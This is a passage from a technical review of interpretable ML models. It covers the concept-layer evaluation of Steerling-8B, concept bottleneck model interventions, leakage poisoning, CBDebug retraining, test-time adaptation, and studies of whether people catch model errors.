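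This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results of Ismail and colleagues, whose design had no remainder and seemed to lose very little. A later change to save memory may explain the difference. It built the discovered concepts from only 256 underlying directions, which may be too few to reproduce a hidden state with thousands of dimensions. In a separate test, this compression lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

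The concept loss of 0.002 looks impressively small, but almost any model would have a small loss here. The labelling program assigned about eight concepts to each test passage, out of 33,732. Suppose a model ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, $p = 8/33{,}732$. Its average loss would be

$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \approx 0.0022$$

which also rounds to 0.002. Guide Labs gives better evidence that the model detects concepts, an AUC of 96.2% on held-out text.

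Even at that AUC, many errors remain when concepts are rare. With eight labels per passage, the average concept is labeled in about one passage in 4,000. A passage without the label outranks one with it 3.8% of the time, so among 4,000 passages of which one has the label, about 150 others would score higher on average. Some of those may contain the concept too, because the program labeled the concepts it found but didn't confirm that others were absent.

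Independence loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after instruction training, so the named and discovered concepts overlapped more in the version people would talk to. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may appear differently in instructions than in ordinary text. The increase is weak evidence that the measures can change with the kind of text.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

Guide Labs built the concept library with an automatic system called Atlas. A language model first tagged 44 million short passages, producing 14 million distinct tags. The system grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller program then learned to label the whole training corpus.

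Madsen and colleagues ran a two-phase study to check whether the concept names meant something to people. In the first phase, nine people judged word lists for 100 concepts without seeing the concepts' names. Each list contained words that were unusually common in passages with that concept. The participants judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent.

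In the second phase, eight people rated how well possible names fitted the same word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other participants wrote from the same words. Names borrowed from related concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

But the study tested the library, not Steerling-8B. It showed that "criminal trials" is a good name for a certain group of passages, but it didn't show that the model's "criminal trials" score tracks only trials. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage can affect their concepts too. They limited it by often feeding the true labels into the last step during training. In a small model, phasing this out early left concept alignment at about 2.6 instead of 3.7.

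The evidence connecting the concept names to the model is the alignment rating of 3.77 from an AI judge. A 4 means that the words a concept promotes mostly fit its name, and a 3 means that they fit only partly. The judge is the same language model that wrote the names, so the errors that led to a wrong name may also affect its rating.

The labels the model learned from were also rough. The judge rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means moderately present. They also apply to whole passages of around 150 tokens. Training combines the strengths at different positions into one probability that the concept appears anywhere in the passage:

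$$k_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

Strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 at three positions give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, the same result as a strength of 0.8 at any one position and 0 at the others. So for most of training, the labels didn't indicate which words expressed a concept. The developers later added about 400 million tokens with labels on individual words.

### Rare, shifted and adversarial text

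Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability on held-out text of the same kind as the training data. They report no tests on rare facts, text from a changed distribution, or prompts that an attacker has altered. It is therefore unknown whether Steerling-8B matches an opaque model on such inputs, or whether its explanations remain reliable.

Rare topics are a particular concern because the library doesn't have a named concept for every topic. If a topic's tags never formed a coherent cluster, it has no named concept, and the model has to represent it with broader concepts, discovered concepts and the remainder. On text about such topics, concept contribution could stay near 88% while the named share fell. Reporting the named share separately for common and rare topics would show whether this happens.

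One result suggests that rare concepts work less well. Near the end of the main training run, the researchers added a concept's own direction to the hidden state and checked whether the concept became active. This failed for less frequent concepts, and about a third never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such additions in training. After they included some later, the score for how strongly the added concept showed up in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, but they don't give separate results for rare concepts.

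Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) comes closest to an adversarial test. It used prompts asking for help with things like weapons and self-harm. The unmodified base model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. When the researchers suppressed harmful concepts and pushed the model towards the concept pattern of a refusal, the share fell to 29%.

These prompts ask for harmful content, but they don't test whether an attacker could find wording that defeats the safeguard. The test also had no matched opaque model for comparison. The concept method did better than a Llama 8B model that the researchers had trained on 10,000 corrective examples, but a model pushed towards refusing would give few harmful answers even if it also refused harmless requests. Guide Labs doesn't report how often that happened.

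### Other readable designs

Steerling-8B is one of several attempts to make part of a language model readable. Gao and colleagues sort them into five families. They are optimistic overall and argue that large models can have an interpretable structure and still perform competitively, but they list a cost for every family:

- **Readable functions.** Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace a network's usual weights with curves that a person can plot. As the models or their inputs grow, they often become slow and unstable to train, and they do worse than standard networks.
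- **Concepts.** A strict bottleneck often loses accuracy because it discards information that the listed concepts don't cover, which is why some designs add a side channel. Another design, Codebook Features, makes the model combine entries from a learned list and needs no labels, but its developers tested it only on fairly small models.
- **Separated representations.** A Backpack model gives each word several fixed "sense" vectors and predicts by adding them up with weights. A reader can inspect the senses, but a transformer still chooses the weights, much as it computes the concept strengths in Steerling-8B.
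- **Modules.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to a few specialised parts. This makes the path traceable but complicates training.
- **Sparsity.** Training pushes the model to switch off most of its pathways, so that a small circuit handles each task. In a weight-sparse transformer, for example, most of the connections are zero. Strong constraints of this kind can make training harder and may reduce capability or robustness.

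Sparsity may make a model less robust, which matters most for rare inputs. Fewer active pathways are easier to follow, but some of the missing ones might have handled those inputs.

Steerling-8B is far behind the strongest opaque models of late 2026. The difference in size is uncertain because developers of those models generally don't publish parameter counts. But four of the six models in the benchmark table, all small ones from 2023 to 2025, already beat Steerling-8B by more than 8 points on average. Llama 3 8B, the most heavily trained of them, used about 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues say their results make an interpretable model at the frontier look feasible, but they are extrapolating from much smaller models.

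The size of the concept layer probably wouldn't keep interpretable models from growing. Most of the layer is two tables with one row per named concept, each as long as the hidden state. In a model with 70 billion parameters and a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, twice as long as Steerling-8B's, the layer would have about 580 million parameters, or 0.8% of the total. But this assumes the larger model uses the same 33,732 named concepts. A model that captures more knowledge would probably need more names to keep the same share of its predictions readable, and someone would have to check that those names still fit.

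## Does being able to correct the model make up for its errors?

Being able to correct a model sometimes makes up for its errors, but the evidence is weaker than the best results suggest. In one experiment, correcting a model's concepts raised its accuracy on noisy pictures from 17% to 84%. But a program that never made mistakes supplied those corrections, while people in user studies often failed to notice a model's errors. Methods that repair a whole model produce more reliable improvements, and most of that improvement doesn't depend on the model being interpretable.

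### The case for accepting a tail gap

Someone can accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate on unusual inputs and still prefer them. The argument is that a person can see why such a model went wrong and fix it, so we should judge the model and its user by how well they do together. For example, a doctor who spots the misleading asthma term in an additive model can set it to zero, which changes the prediction for every later patient with asthma.

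How much would a reviewer have to fix? Suppose a model has accuracy $A$, and the reviewer corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. The accuracy afterwards is

$$A_{\text{after}} = A + r(1-A) - sA$$

On the corrupted bird photographs, the best concept bottleneck model (CBM) scored 50.8% and the black box scored 59.1%. A reviewer who never changed a right answer to a wrong one would have to fix about 17% of the CBM's mistakes to close that gap. If the reviewer made 5% of the right answers wrong, they would have to fix about 22% of the mistakes. The weakest CBM scored 35.1%, so a reviewer would have to fix 37% of its mistakes to match the black box, even without making any right answers wrong.

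Those targets look achievable, but people can review a black box's answers too. A birdwatcher can see that a bird the model labeled a woodpecker is a gull without looking at concept scores. Being able to correct an interpretable model is therefore an advantage only if its readable parts help reviewers fix more mistakes than they would from the answers alone.

### Overwriting a concept score

A concept intervention corrects a CBM's concepts for a single input. Suppose a model has to choose between two birds using three concepts.

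| Concept | Model's score | Weight for red-winged blackbird | Weight for grackle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoulder patch | 0.1 | 3 | −2 |
| Black body | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Long tail | 0.6 | −1 | 2 |

1. The linear last step multiplies scores by weights and adds them up. The blackbird gets 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.6 and the grackle gets −0.2 + 0.9 + 1.2 = 1.9, so the model answers "grackle".
2. An expert looks at the photograph and sees a red patch in the shadow, which the model missed. The expert changes that score from 0.1 to 1.
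3. The last step recalculates both totals. The blackbird gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and reaches 3.3. The grackle loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and drops to 0.1.
4. The answer changes to "red-winged blackbird".

Concept interventions let an expert correct a bird classifier by recognising a red patch, without having to identify the species. This is their best feature, because someone may be able to see a bone spur without knowing how to grade the arthritis. But each correction applies to only one photograph, and the model will miss the patch again on the next bird in shadow.

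A correct intervention can also do harm if the scores contain leakage, because the intervention erases the extra information the model was using. Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage measures strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions, so a team could measure leakage before relying on corrections.

### Why corrections can fail on noisy pictures

Many newer designs make up for missing concepts by letting extra information from the picture reach the last step. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* found that this information can make corrections nearly useless on shifted pictures.

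The clearest example is the concept embedding model (CEM). For each concept, it computes two lists of numbers from the picture, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction only chooses between them. If the picture is noisy, the noise affects both lists, so the last step receives unfamiliar numbers even when every concept is right. The paper calls this problem leakage poisoning. In a plain CBM, by contrast, a correction writes in a fixed number that doesn't depend on the picture.

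One test used photographs of 50 kinds of animal. To imitate an incomplete list, the researchers kept a random 10% of the 85 available concepts (eight or nine per photograph). They made noisy versions of the photographs by changing up to 10% of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. A program filled in the true concept values in place of an expert. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
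|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 76.3 | 69.6 | 15.4 | 69.6 |
| CEM | 90.1 | 96.7 | 17.4 | 35.5 |
| CEM trained for interventions | 88.7 | 96.8 | 20.0 | 42.1 |
| MixCEM | 88.7 | 98.5 | 16.7 | 83.7 |
| True concepts only, no picture | – | 76.4 | – | 76.4 |
| Black box | 89.3 | – | – | – |

With every listed concept corrected, the CEM classified 35.5% of the noisy pictures correctly. A simple classifier given the same true concepts but no picture got 76.4% right. When the list included all 85 concepts, the corrected CEM reached 44.8% on noisy pictures, while the simple classifier reached 100%.

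The plain CBM did not have this problem, since its corrected accuracy was the same on clean and noisy pictures. But correcting it on clean pictures lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%, probably because the true values replaced scores that contained extra useful information.

MixCEM, the paper's own design, tries to use the extra information only when it is trustworthy. It represents concept $i$ as

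$$\mathbf{c}_i = \bar{\mathbf{c}}_i + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\big)\, r_i(x)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_i$ is a fixed list of numbers, $r_i(x)$ is an adjustment computed from the picture $x$, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the model's probability that the concept is present. $H$ is the uncertainty of that probability, from 0 to 1. At a probability of 0.99, $H$ is about 0.08 and the model keeps 92% of the adjustment. At 0.5, $H$ is 1 and the adjustment disappears. Training also rewards the model for giving the right answer from the fixed lists alone, and it randomly drops adjustments so that the model learns to manage without them.

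With all concepts corrected, MixCEM beat the CEM by 48 points on the noisy animal pictures. But the method depends on the model having low confidence on unusual pictures. If the model made a wrong prediction with high confidence, most of the misleading adjustment would remain.

MixCEM's advantage also varied between tests. In one, the researchers trained models on handwritten digits and tested them on photographed house numbers. With all listed concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's but only about 3 points higher than a probabilistic CBM's. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP supplied the concept labels, MixCEM scored 88.9% on noisy pictures after all corrections, below the 91.3% achieved using the true concepts alone. The researchers suggest that errors in the concept labels explain this.

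These results show how much a perfect expert could help. Without corrections, MixCEM got only 16.7% of the noisy animals right, about the same as the plain CBM, so nearly all of its accuracy on those pictures came from the corrections. Real experts make mistakes, and some noise is bad enough to hide the concept from them too, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also gives no accuracy for the black box on noisy pictures, so the gap between it and MixCEM before correction is unknown.

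### Removing a concept and retraining

Changing the model itself is a more lasting repair. Enouen and Galhotra asked people to mark misleading concepts, removed those concepts, and retrained the model using CBDebug. Their text-based concept bottleneck model (CBM) was a post-hoc CBM (PCBM) built on CLIP.

Six computer science graduate students chose the concepts. For PIP-Net, the prototype network, they looked at the ten image patches that best matched each prototype and marked prototypes that didn't focus on the animal. For the CBM, they read the list of concept names and marked those that seemed irrelevant.

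CBDebug then uses those choices as follows:

1. It scores every training photograph for the removed concepts. A high score for "lake", for example, suggests a water background.
2. It makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that birds and backgrounds are unrelated.
3. It trains a small classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a pairing of label and background came from the shuffled copy, and gives the photograph a weight of $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Waterbirds on land are rare in the real data but common after shuffling. If $\eta$ is 0.875, the weight is 7.
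4. It blends pictures of the removed concepts into photographs with low weights. A waterbird on water might get some bamboo, for example.
5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered photographs.

One student's choices on Waterbirds gave waterbirds on land an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6. This raises the land backgrounds' share of the total weight among waterbirds from 5% to about 39%. To break the link between bird type and background completely, that share would have to reach about 74%, the share of land backgrounds in the whole training set. The weights therefore remove only part of the shortcut.

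The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Text-based CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Text-based CBM, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Deleting the marked concepts helped PIP-Net a little but hurt the CBM badly. The CBM used only about 10 to 30 concepts, against 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so it had fewer left to use. Because the training photographs still contained the shortcut, ordinary retraining helped little, except for the CBM on Waterbirds.

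CBDebug did better in all four cases, although its result for the CBM on Waterbirds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. In that case, most of the gain came from the weights. Without the blended pictures, worst-group accuracy was 55.6%, slightly higher than with them.

The researchers also let a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, choose the concepts. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is linked to gender, worst-group accuracy for recognising hair colour rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On photographs of skin lesions with misleading marks such as rulers and ink, the repair raised the AUC from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.58, which is still too weak to use.

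### Models that adapt without a person

Some methods correct the model without a human reviewer. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts some of its parameters as new, unlabelled inputs arrive. Tent, for example, adjusts a network to make its answers more confident. It uses only the network's outputs, so it also works on black boxes.

Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoTTA*, use the prototypes instead. Their method makes the matches between an input and the prototypes more decisive by minimising

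$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} c_i \sum_{p \in P_i} w_p\, H(\bar{s}_{ip})$$

Here $R$ is the set of inputs with at least one strong match, $c_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer for input $i$, and $P_i$ is the set of prototypes for the class it predicted. The weight of prototype $p$ in the last step is $w_p$, and $\bar{s}_{ip}$ is its similarity to the input, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The uncertainty $H$ is highest at a similarity of 0.5 and drops to 0.97 at 0.6 and 0.47 at 0.9, so the method pushes similarities away from 0.5. This can strengthen the wrong prototypes if the predicted class is wrong, so the method skips inputs without a strong match.

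The researchers tested four prototype networks on corrupted pictures and text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the corruptions. The hybrid version combines the prototype method with a generic one.

| Task | Clean inputs | No adaptation | Best generic method | ProtoTTA | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 85.4 | 51.9 | 58.9 | 60.1 | – |
| Dog breeds | 90.8 | 52.8 | 57.2 | – | 57.7 |
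| Prostate tissue | 63.4 | 31.6 | 55.7 | 55.2 | 55.8 |
| Product reviews | 92.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 81.3 | – |

On birds, ProtoTTA gained 8.2 points and the best generic method, EATA, gained 7.0. ProtoTTA was ahead on all 13 corruptions, so the difference is probably real, but it is small. On prostate tissue, adaptation gained about 24 points whether or not it used the prototypes, and plain ProtoTTA was slightly behind three of the generic methods. Even after the best adaptation, the bird model's accuracy was 25 points lower than on clean photographs.

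ProtoTTA has a practical advantage over EATA, which needs about 2,000 examples from the original data. A hospital that receives a model without its training data couldn't use EATA. Like ProtoTTA, Tent doesn't need the original data, but ProtoTTA beat it by 6.1 points on birds.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested every method only on prototype networks. The generic methods, which produced most of the gains, would also run on a black box, so these results give little reason to expect adaptation to close a tail gap.

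*Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* does something similar for CBMs, using unlabelled pictures from the new setting to adjust the concept directions and the last step. The paper, by Choi and co-workers, reports accuracy gains of up to 28%, which bring CBMs to about the level of classifiers without concepts. That is a large improvement, but the black box was sometimes a weak baseline, doing barely better than guessing on Waterbirds. A fair test of the advantage of concepts would also adapt the black box to the same unlabelled pictures.

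### Who notices the error?

A person has to suspect an error before correcting it. Enouen and Galhotra's students were told in their instructions that the models had learned shortcuts and that the CBM's list deliberately included some misleading concepts, a warning that a radiologist doesn't get with an ordinary case.

Even with that help, the two students who reviewed each trained model often disagreed about the text-based CBM. Their choices agreed only 51.4% of the time on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net. Picture patches may have been easier to judge than names like "lacelike", which could describe either a feather or a background. CBDebug still improved the CBM's average results, so a repair can help even when reviewers pick different concepts.

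Reviewing single cases seems harder. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and co-workers, 2022) showed people explanations of image classifiers' answers, including some from ProtoPNet. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. When they used the explanations to pick the correct answer from four options, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

If reviewers accepted 60% of a CBM's wrong answers, they could fix at most the other 40%. On corrupted birds, the weakest CBM needs 37% of its errors fixed, so that would be barely enough, and only if reviewers fixed every error they noticed and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. The best CBM needs 17%, which would leave a larger margin. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide.

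Seeing how a model works can even make its errors harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and co-workers (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw how the model worked, and others saw the same model as a black box. Participants who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but those who saw a model's workings, simple or not, were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These mistakes were on unusual apartments, so the study is especially relevant to rare inputs.

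This study tested ordinary participants rather than trained experts with time to inspect a model. The doctors who found misleading patterns in additive models could study each curve at leisure before anyone used the model. There is therefore better evidence that people can find flaws by inspecting a whole model in advance than that they can catch its mistakes one case at a time.

Checking all 112 attributes of a bird at three seconds each takes more than five minutes, and an expert who can do that could probably have named the bird directly. Correcting the model is more practical for the knee x-rays, which have ten concepts. It also makes sense only for cases that someone has reason to doubt, because checking every case would remove much of the benefit of using a model.

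### The same repair budget for a black box

Much of the repair work in these studies would carry over to a black box. CBDebug assigns weights to the photographs, so a team could inspect a CBM to find a shortcut and then train a black box on the reweighted data, though Enouen and Galhotra didn't try this.

CBDebug was also compared with two automatic methods that need neither a reviewer nor an interpretable model. On Waterbirds, PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy was 71.7% with one of these methods, 75.4% with the other, Learning from Failure, and 79.4% with CBDebug. On MetaShift, it was 56.0% with Learning from Failure and 57.3% with CBDebug. The students' choices therefore added about 4 points on Waterbirds and 1 point on MetaShift over the better automatic method, and CBDebug's results varied by about as much between sessions.

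On Waterbirds, the average black box in Bell and colleagues' review scored 78.4% on the worst group. The repaired PIP-Net did about as well, and the repaired CBM did far worse. The comparison is rough because the models used different underlying networks and the black boxes had the benefit of background labels. But those labels are also a kind of human feedback, and a team with a few hours could label backgrounds instead of reviewing concepts.

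Labelling backgrounds helps only if the team already suspects that the model uses them as a shortcut. An interpretable model has an advantage when nobody knows what the shortcut is, because "harbor" and "lake" appear in its list of important concepts even if nobody thought to check for water. The team might find the same problem from a black box's errors on unusual photographs, but only if it has such photographs and looks at them.

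Case-by-case corrections are harder to reproduce with a black box, because it has no concept scores to overwrite. But a team could pair the black box with the simple classifier that uses only an expert's concept judgements. In the animal test with an incomplete concept list, the black box got 89.3% of clean pictures right, and the simple classifier got 76.4% of noisy ones right when given the true concepts. MixCEM scored 88.7% on clean pictures without corrections and 83.7% on noisy ones with every concept corrected. If the expert fills in the concepts only for noisy pictures, MixCEM beats the pair by about 7 points on those pictures and has no advantage on clean ones.
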